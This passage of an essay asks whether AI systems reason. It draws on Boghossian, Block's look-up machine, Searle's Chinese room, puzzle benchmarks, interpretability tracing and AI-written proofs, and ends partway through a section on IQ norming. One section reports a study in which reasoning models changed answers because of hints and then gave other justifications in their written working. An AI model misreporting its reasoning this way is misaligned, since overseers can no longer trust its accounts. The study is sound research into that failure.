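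Infants count as intelligent on this view, even though they can't yet state a proposition. Feser explains that immaturity or brain damage can block the abilities that normally flow from intelligence. He must therefore mean "capacity" in a broad sense, in which a baby already has the capacity for language that it will later use. The tradition usually distinguishes humans from other animals by their capacity for abstraction, so a dog that finds its way home across a city has no intelligence in this sense. Anyone who thinks the dog shows some intelligence will conclude that the requirement is too strict.

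Feser also thinks that no current AI system meets this requirement. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so they can only simulate intelligence. This argument doesn't depend on the mistakes they make. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, whose tricks we know aren't magic, however convincing, because they use sleight of hand and illusion.

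The comparison works for magic because everyone agrees that sleight of hand can't produce it, but people disagree about whether physical processes can produce intelligence. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of signals, such as voltages and chemicals, yet humans grasp meanings. Feser can reply that the human intellect isn't wholly material, as he argues elsewhere, but somebody who rejects that view has no reason to accept his verdict on machines. They could still accept his definition of intelligence and ask whether a machine might satisfy it.

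### Seeing that the conclusion follows

Boghossian adds a requirement he calls the Taking Condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason. In the rain example, Boghossian must regard the first two beliefs as good grounds for the third, because it isn't enough for them to cause it.

He arrives at this by asking why inference matters in the theory of knowledge. When a person infers something, the premises become the person's reason for believing the conclusion, the reason can be good or bad, and we hold the person responsible for reasoning well or badly. He then considers the various things people call inference. Deliberate reasoning, such as working out a proof, clearly has all three features. He thinks that quick, effortless reasoning and the reasoning of young children have them too. In one of his examples, a boy called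 Jack is looking for Jill in hide-and-seek and sees her bicycle leaning against a tree. Jack reasons that she wouldn't have left it against the tree she was hiding behind, so she must be behind another one.

Computers don't qualify, because we hold their designers or users responsible for what the computers do. Boghossian doubts that plovers and other animals qualify either, since they don't seem to have the necessary control over their thoughts.

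The Taking Condition leads to a puzzle that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose a woman believes that it rained and that if it rained, the streets are wet. According to the condition, she also has to take these beliefs to support the conclusion that the streets are wet. But if that is just a third belief, she needs another inference to get from all three to the conclusion. That inference requires a fourth belief, and so on without end. Boghossian replies that some general states guide what we do without any further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right acts on that intention without inferring which stroke to play.

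Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, objects that the tennis player does make an inference. The player believes that the ball is coming to the left, combines this with the plan and forms the intention to play a backhand, too fast for conscious thought. Smithies also argues that the condition demands too much of ordinary thinkers. A toddler with only a few words hears the front door open and says "Dada!" A dog hears the door and fetches a ball to play catch. Both know who has come home, and it is hard to see how they could know it except by inference, but neither is likely to have the concept of one thing supporting another.

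Boghossian answers that adults who reason quickly tacitly take their premises to support the conclusion, much as people still follow the rules for using a phone after they stop thinking about them. He conjectures that children acquire the idea that one thing follows from another at around three or four. His answer may apply to Jack, but it doesn't apply to the toddler or the dog.

The argument from responsibility doesn't settle the matter either. We don't blame toddlers or dogs for their actions, as Smithies points out, yet they act for reasons. If a lack of responsibility doesn't prevent them from acting for reasons, it needn't prevent them from believing things for reasons. Crispin Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, also concludes that philosophers should drop the Taking Condition.

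Even if Boghossian is right about inference, his condition is the wrong threshold for intelligence. He chose the kind of inference that matters for judging whether people's beliefs are rational, much as Barrow chose the kind of intelligence that matters in schools. He allows that a looser notion of inference, in which the contents of states affect which states follow, may fit animals and machines. As a compromise, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that being guided by a built-in rule is already a way of taking the premises to support the conclusion, and that only the more explicit kind requires being ready to endorse the step.

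### Five requirements and five cases

The table shows how each requirement applies to each case. The verdicts in the fourth row follow Feser and the tradition he defends, and those in the fifth row follow Boghossian.

| Requirement | Thermostat | Calculator | Theorem prover | Infant | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs depend on inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible use of information towards a goal | No | No | Only within logic | Yes | Yes |
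| Combining contents so that a conclusion follows | No | Only if its symbols have contents | Only if its symbols have contents | Perhaps, in simple cases | Probably, in simple cases |
| Abstract concepts and propositions | No | No | No, only an imitation | Has the capacity but can't use it yet | No |
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | No | No | No | No | No |

The first requirement excludes nothing, and the last two exclude dogs. Flexibility gives plausible results for all five cases, but it would also include the immune system. The third requirement is closest to what people ordinarily mean by reasoning, but it is hard to apply to a machine. It depends on whether the machine's symbols mean anything and how the machine gets from one to the next, neither of which can be seen in its answers.

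### Block's look-up machine

Block wrote *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to refute the view that a machine is intelligent if it replies sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, regardless of how it works inside. He first puts this view in its strongest form. Because human judges may be gullible or prejudiced, he supposes instead that someone has found a fair definition of a "sensible" reply. Intelligence in conversation would then be the *capacity* to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The word "capacity" allows for people who are intelligent but don't show it, because they are paralysed or prefer to act stupid.

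Block then describes a machine that has this capacity:

1. English has a finite number of words, so there is only a finite number of different strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings make sense as conversations in which at least one side always replies sensibly. A very large and clever team, with plenty of time and money, could in principle list them all. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
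3. The machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way for an hour.
4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types, so according to the definition it is intelligent.
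5. But all it does is find sentences in a list. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

The definition is therefore wrong. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view that Block calls psychologism.

Block supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at the same time and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. Once we know this, his play is no longer evidence that he is good at chess. Block denies that, by the same reasoning, every computer program only reflects its programmers' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong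 to its parents. The look-up machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, and Block adds that this would be true even if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

Block's view also does not require machines to think as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes only one way of producing sensible replies.

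### Could the table exist?

An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. To estimate its size, Block starts with the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

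Block answers that it doesn't matter if the look-up machine is too big to fit in the universe, because he is criticising a claim about what intelligence *is*. If being intelligent simply meant being able to reply sensibly, an unintelligent thing with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and the look-up machine is not a contradiction. He also suggests that a smaller version might be physically possible. The programmers could use a vocabulary of 850 words, store the conversations as a branching tree to avoid repetition, and add a few of the tricks that let ELIZA seem to follow a conversation. The machine wouldn't have to be perfect, since real people get bored, misread questions and complain about how long the test is taking.

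His first answer works well against a definition of intelligence, but much less well against someone who only treats sensible conversation as evidence of it. If no table could be big enough, then any real machine that talks sensibly for hours on any topic must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. Newell and Simon made a related point when they described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence should be defined as the ability to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block replied that Dennett had conceded his main point, because the new definition depends on what happens inside the machine.

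He is right about that, but Dennett's version also makes the look-up machine less of a worry in practice. An LLM is far too small to contain Block's table, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. That doesn't establish that it reasons. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at how it solves particular problems.

### The Chinese room

Block's argument excludes a machine with very simple processing. Searle tries to exclude every machine that is said to understand only because it runs the right program. He had in mind Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer,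 and some researchers claimed that the programs understood the stories.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large quantity of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the papers contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he sends out are the answers. With a good enough set of rules, the answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer that runs the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

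The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's argument in two premises. If strong AI, in Searle's sense, is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it. But Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false.

This matters for reasoning because a conclusion about hamburgers needs premises about hamburgers. If Searle is right, the symbols in a theorem prover or a calculator are about something only in the minds of the people who use them. The machine then has no premises, so it isn't reasoning.

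The best-known response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

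According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Block and the philosopher David Cole doubt that this follows. If Searle memorised the program, the result might be more like two minds in one head. Cole imagines people asking the room ordinary questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anybody understood the conversation, it would be someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese would not show whether anyone did.

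The reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, since something in the room could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. But it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. Searle complains that the reply's supporters have only the good answers as evidence, and Block's look-up machine shows that good answers aren't enough. Block thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems would be intelligent and others would not, depending on how their internal states affect one another.

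### Antiqua et Nova

The Vatican's doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) argues that "intelligence" means different things for people and for AI. It describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person. In AI, the word has a functional sense, because people judge a system by whether it produces suitable responses, "regardless of how those responses are generated". Block's look-up machine would do very well by that standard, so he would share the Vatican's objection to it.

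The note takes its account of human intelligence from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two ways it works. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio* is the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. The two need each other, because an argument has to start from something one grasps directly. (Boghossian's account has a similar structure, since he thinks we know by intuition that the simplest inferences are sound.) The note adds that this capacity belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", which makes it intelligence in the threshold sense.

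But the note also includes much more than reasoning in human intelligence, which it says develops in a living body and through relationships, and involves emotion, moral judgement and openness to truth, goodness and beauty. It gives illness, reconciliation and a sunset as examples of experiences a person can learn from. It says AI can perform tasks but can't think, or at most does "calculative" thinking. The note concludes that the word "intelligence" can be misleading when people apply it to AI, which it regards as a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it.

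Some of this is compatible with intelligent machines. Human intelligence might well involve love and conscience, while a machine or a dog had a simpler kind that consisted only of reasoning. The Vatican offers less argument for its stronger claim that machines don't think at all. It states in a footnote that even if a future AGI appeared truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature". This decides the question before anyone has looked at how such a system works. Block had to describe his machine's inner workings before he could call it unintelligent, and he allowed that a different machine might be intelligent.

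The note also keeps the two senses apart because, if intelligence were only the performance of tasks, people might come to value one another by the work they can do. It insists that human dignity doesn't depend on ability, and mentions unborn children, people who are unconscious and old people who are suffering. This is a good reason not to measure a person's worth by performance, but it doesn't show whether a machine can draw a conclusion from premises.

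### Intelligent but far below human level

None of the five requirements involves doing as well as the average human. A small boy looking for his friend behind a tree meets even Boghossian's, which is the strictest. Searle similarly distinguishes how well someone understands from whether they understand at all. He understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German and not at all in Chinese. He counts his poor grasp of German as understanding, but says his adding machine is "not in that line of business".

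If reasoning is the threshold for intelligence, a machine could be intelligent and still be worse than nearly every adult at nearly everything. For example, a robot might be able to infer from the sound of the front door that somebody has come home, and make a few similar inferences, but nothing harder. It would be useless for office work and would fail the Turing test. But it would still have some intelligence, and so count as an artificial intelligence in the threshold sense, provided that it really inferred these things and did not just look them up.

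A system can also perform far above the human average without reasoning its way to any of its answers. Block describes a man of very low intelligence with a photographic memory, who memorises replies that a team of brilliant philosophers has written for him. He can now hold a brilliant philosophical conversation, but in the comparative sense he is as unintelligent as before. However, if he wanted to seem clever and worked out that memorising the replies would do it, then he does have thought and reason, at least to a small degree, and the evidence is his plan rather than anything he says about philosophy.

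## Do current AI systems reason?

An LLM is trained on a large share of what people have published. Like Block's man with the photographic memory, it may give a good answer only because somebody else worked it out first. To find out whether LLMs reason, researchers therefore need problems that a model can't have memorised, or a way to examine what happens inside it.

Much of this research concerns reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. The name implies that these models reason, but the experiments are meant to test whether they do.

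### Apple's puzzles

In the best-known test, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions in training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty step by step without changing the rules.

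| Puzzle | Task | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. | More disks. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. |
| Checker Jumping | Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, never moving backwards. | More checkers. With *n* of each colour, it takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. |
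| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. | More pairs of actors and agents. |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack. | More blocks. |

The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each made 25 attempts at each level, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles got harder and then collapsed to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In Checker Jumping it came at around four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and in River Crossing at around three pairs (11 moves).

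Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method, so that they only had to carry it out, hardly helped. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve. It solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at a river crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data.

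"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) concludes that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". This claim is more modest than the title suggests, since it allows for some reasoning below the thresholds. The paper also acknowledges that the puzzles it used to test the models are a narrow sample of the problems people reason about.

### Long answers and impossible crossings

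Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the LLM Claude Opus, blames the design of the tests. One objection is that some solutions are too long for the models to write out. LLMs produce text in short pieces called tokens, and a Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten of them. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about twelve disks, so even a model that understands the method perfectly can't write out the solution for fifteen. Some models stopped partway and output a note that this was to keep the answer short.

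Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked models wrong for not solving such puzzles. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for fifteen disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

Including the impossible crossings was a mistake, and Apple's revised paper drops them, along with towers of more than twelve disks. The objection about length is weaker. A solution for eight disks takes 255 moves and only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around the fortieth, too early for a token limit to explain it. The programs are also weak evidence, because many textbooks include one for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues compare asking for a program to letting a student use software in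 an exam on integration.

But a sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that reasoning has broken down. Suppose that a solver understands the puzzle and gets each move right with probability 0.99. The chance of a perfect solution of *L* moves, if slips are independent, is

*P* = 0.99ᴸ

A solver that makes a mistake once in a hundred moves has a 73% chance of finishing five disks without error, 8% for eight and about 0.003% for ten, so its performance will seem to collapse around eight disks. A constant error rate can't explain why Claude failed earlier with twelve disks than with ten, so something else was going wrong too.

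### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long, but the model still had trouble at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. The River Crossing results were very different when they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, because difficulty depends less on the number of pairs than on how few safe routes there are.

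Newer models fail in similar ways. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and again found high accuracy on easy versions and abrupt drops on harder ones. They argue that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies the chances of getting each move right, as above, predicts a sharp drop in accuracy for any solver who sometimes makes mistakes. They also define reasoning as a series of steps that are all valid, which would mean that the man who blamed the rain for streets that a cleaning lorry had wet was not reasoning.

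Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy and had them write down each move and the position after it. When OpenAI's o4-mini made a mistake in Checker Jumping, it had usually chosen a correct move but copied the board wrongly, typically losing one checker from a long row of the same colour. GPT-5.2 tended to add one. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves.

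Pushkin and Abbé then asked the model for one step at a time, repeating each request several times. Where the answers disagreed, they had the model work out eight moves ahead from nearby positions and took a vote. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. People also make clerical errors such as losing count in a row of identical letters, and it would be strange to treat such an error as proof that somebody can't reason.

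All of these models date from 2025, and the thresholds have probably changed since. The puzzles establish that such models were unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures, but not how they arrived at the moves they got right.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

An LLM asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might answer "Austin" because it has learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. It might also give that answer by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

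In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains the method. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. They then map which features activate which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for the concept of a capital, led to "Austin".

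A map like this is only a hypothesis about what the model does, so the researchers tested it. They kept the question about Dallas the same, but suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California. The output was "Sacramento", or "Atlanta" when they activated features for Georgia instead.

This is evidence about process because it shows that the answer depends on the middle step. Finding a feature for Texas would not have been enough to show this. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that researchers can often extract information from a model that the model doesn't use. Similarly, one can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree makes no use of that record. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classifier that can tell with 94% accuracy whether a statement is true from the activity in the middle of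 a small LLM, but that alone doesn't show whether the statement's truth affects anything the LLM does. In the Dallas experiment, replacing the Texas features would have made no difference if the model hadn't been using them.

The swap also shows that the second step is general, since it produces the capital of whichever state it is given. Block's look-up machine has no middle step to replace.

Freire and colleagues report a similar result for a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the moves it predicted.

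The inference about Dallas is very easy, and the tracing also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the longer route. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that an LLM sometimes goes through an intermediate conclusion, but not how often it does.

### The hints they left out

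The working that reasoning models write out isn't a reliable record of how they reach their answers. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the written working mentioned the hint.

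Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the working usually gave some other justification for the answer. The working that left out the hint was on average longer than the working that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The tracing research found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

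These results undermine any argument that an LLM must be reasoning because it writes out sensible steps, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't reason. People can reason, even though they sometimes have a poor idea of why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Similarly, a model that moves from "the professor favours C" to "C" may well have made a different inference from the one it wrote down.

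### A proof nobody had written

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, too, the two differ only in their minus signs. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so calculating the determinant of a 100 × 100 grid takes something like a million steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for an *n* × *n* grid, or roughly 10³⁰ for a 100 × 100 grid.

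Valiant conjectured that no method that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power *nᵏ* equals exp(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* log *n* however large *k* is, so no fixed power is enough. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

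High scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, raise two doubts that this proof does not. The model may have already seen the answers or something close to them, and many questions ask only for a final answer, which a model can guess. Guessing that VP ≠ VNP would have been easy, since most specialists believed it, but a guess would not have produced a proof. Someone would also have had to find the proof before storing it in a table like Block's.

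Another result from the same week is even harder to explain as repeating what people have written. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's models that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it was 2.

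AI systems' methods can also be unfamiliar. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on OpenAI's October proof. She found in it "a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "alien craziness". If that description is fair, the system did not find the proof by imitating specialists. As with Block's Martians, an unfamiliar method is no reason to deny that the system reasoned.

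A system that produces a new proof can't have recalled it, but it may have found it by mechanical search. In 1996 a conventional theorem prover called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had defeated mathematicians for about sixty years, using a search that few people would call thinking. But blind search would be hopeless for a long proof in a rich area of mathematics, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially, as Newell and Simon described. A system that finds such a proof must have some way to pick out the few steps worth trying. That makes it far more likely that the system combines ideas because of how they bear on one another, though only tracing its computation could confirm this.

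In some cases, researchers say that the ideas behind a result came from an AI system. Aaronson quotes three computer scientists who published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own work was to verify and simplify the argument.

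### Failing where people succeed

People often conclude that an AI system doesn't reason if it fails at something most humans can do. Keller and Eisenmann trace this to the assumption that a machine either thinks at a human level or doesn't think at all. They cite Shojaee and colleagues as an example, which is a little unfair given how limited the Apple paper's conclusion was. But the assumption is common. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds it in academic publishers' rules, which state that LLMs "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

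Concluding that AI systems don't reason because they fail at the Tower of Hanoi assumes that anything that reasons does so as reliably as people do. This assumption is false, because small children can reason about where a friend is hiding but can't solve the puzzle with eight disks. Many adults would also make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves it requires.

Keller and Eisenmann prefer to think of cognitive ability as a continuum. They are right that how well something reasons is a matter of degree, but we can still ask whether it reasons at all, just as some things are dry even though wetness comes in degrees. It is a mistake to draw the line between reasoning and not reasoning at human performance.

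Failures can nevertheless be good evidence that a system does not reason when they show that relevant information makes no difference to what it does. Kornblith's frog seems not to reason because it keeps swallowing lead pellets, not because people would do better. The psychologist Tomer Ullman looked for failures of this kind in GPT-3.5. In a standard test, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she believes it contains chocolate. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 got her belief wrong. Keller and Eisenmann report a later study in which many such errors disappeared once the story spelled out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. In those cases the model had lacked a premise, and it drew the right conclusion once it had one.

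Freire and colleagues cite research in which LLMs reason less robustly than people and are worse at transferring what they have learned to new kinds of problem. They conclude that there is too little support for attributing "human-like reasoning" to LLMs. They may be right, but "human-like" is a higher standard than the threshold, since a dog can reason without its reasoning being very human-like.

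Lin suggests asking which tasks a system performs reliably and describing its abilities in those terms. This is good advice for somebody deciding whether to use an LLM. But using it to decide whether the LLM reasons replaces a process criterion with a *performance criterion*. A performance criterion tests how good the answers are, whatever produced them, so Block's look-up machine would pass.

### Which requirements LLMs meet

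LLMs meet the requirement of using information flexibly towards a goal. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote out several wrong solutions before reaching a right one, which neither a thermostat nor a calculator does. Finding a proof that specialists had failed to find for decades takes much more flexibility.

The Dallas experiment is the best evidence that current AI systems also combine contents so that a conclusion follows from premises. It closely fits Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, since a general rule leads from one representation to the next. But it doesn't show whether the representations have contents, as Searle would demand. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that they could have any. They imagine a very clever octopus that taps the messages between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It chats convincingly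 until a reply depends on things on land that it has never observed.

One response, which Freire and colleagues discuss but doubt, is that a concept gets its meaning from its role in inference. On that view, a feature that "Dallas" activates, and that leads the model to "Austin" when the question is about capitals, comes close to meaning Texas. The octopus argument is also stronger against some kinds of reasoning than others. An LLM trained only on text has never tasted popcorn or looked through a plastic bag, and the popcorn test suggests that this matters. But mathematicians know the permanent of a matrix through its definition and what follows from it, rather than through the senses, and an LLM has access to both the definition and its consequences.

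None of these experiments can test whether a model has abstract concepts in the sense Feser requires. Anthropic's researchers did find that some of the same features are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, which suggests a representation that isn't tied to any one word. Feser could accept this and still deny that the model has the concept, since tracing can only find more physical patterns.

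Boghossian's Taking Condition is not much easier to test. The omitted hints count against LLMs here, since the considerations a model wrote down were often not the ones that had changed its answer. A finished proof shows which claims support which, but a system could write "therefore" in the right places without taking any claim to support another. If LLMs fail this condition, so do toddlers and dogs, and failing it is no reason to call any of them non-intelligent.

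## Comparison with the average human

AI researchers usually report how systems score against people rather than whether the systems reason. Psychologists developed the methods for this kind of comparison long before LLMs, mainly to rank schoolchildren.

### From mental age to IQ

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published a set of short tests for picking out children who needed special teaching. In the 1908 version, they sorted the tests by the age at which most children could pass them. A typical five-year-old could copy a square, for example, and a typical eight-year-old could count backwards from twenty. An eight-year-old who passed the tests for age six but not those for age seven had a mental age of six.

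In 1912 the psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age. Lewis Terman at Stanford University multiplied the result by 100, which gives an eight-year-old with a mental age of six an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 75. The method doesn't work for adults, because people stop getting better at intelligence tests once they grow up. A forty-year-old who did as well as a typical twenty-year-old would have an IQ of 50.

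Modern tests drop mental age and use this formula:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

An IQ score compares a person's test result with those of a sample of people of about the same age. It is calculated as 100 + 15 × (*x* − mean)/standard deviation, where *x* is the number of points the person scores and the standard deviation measures how widely the sample's scores are spread. Suppose the mean is 50 points and the standard deviation is 10. A woman who scores 60 has an IQ of 100 + 15 × (60 − 50)/10, or 115. If the scores follow a bell curve, she did better than about 84% of her age group.

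IQ is therefore a *norm-referenced score*, which gives a person's position within a population rather than an amount of ability. Somebody with an IQ of 100 is not twice as intelligent as somebody with an IQ of 50. The scale also has no score that means no intelligence at all. A stone would score 0 on the invented test, and the formula would give it an IQ of 25, though real tests don't report scores that low.

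### The Flynn effect

During the twentieth century, IQ test scores in many countries rose by roughly three points a decade. This is known as the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries in 1987. Test publishers respond by periodically testing a new sample of people and resetting the average score to 100.

Suppose that after thirty years the mean on the invented test has risen from 50 points to 56, while the standard deviation is still 10. Another woman of the same age now takes the test, gives the same answers as the first woman and scores 60. Her IQ is 100 + 15 × (60 − 56)/10, or 106, which puts her ahead of about 66% of her age group. Because other people have improved, her IQ is nine points lower than the first woman's, and the stone's IQ has also fallen by nine points.

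Flynn thought IQ scores rose because, as countries industrialised, people changed which problems they practised and considered worth solving. Scores have since started to fall in some European countries, so the same answers would now earn a higher IQ there.

This is fine in a test for placing children in schools, where the purpose is to compare them with others of their age. But it makes IQ a poor model for deciding whether something has intelligence, because a person's IQ can fall when other people get better schooling, even if that person thinks as well as before.

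### Smarter than whom?

The philosopher Devin Curry argues that everyday talk about intelligence is "irreducibly comparative". To call people smart or stupid is to claim that they solve intellectual problems better or worse than most of their peers. The judgment also depends on which problems the speaker thinks are worth solving.

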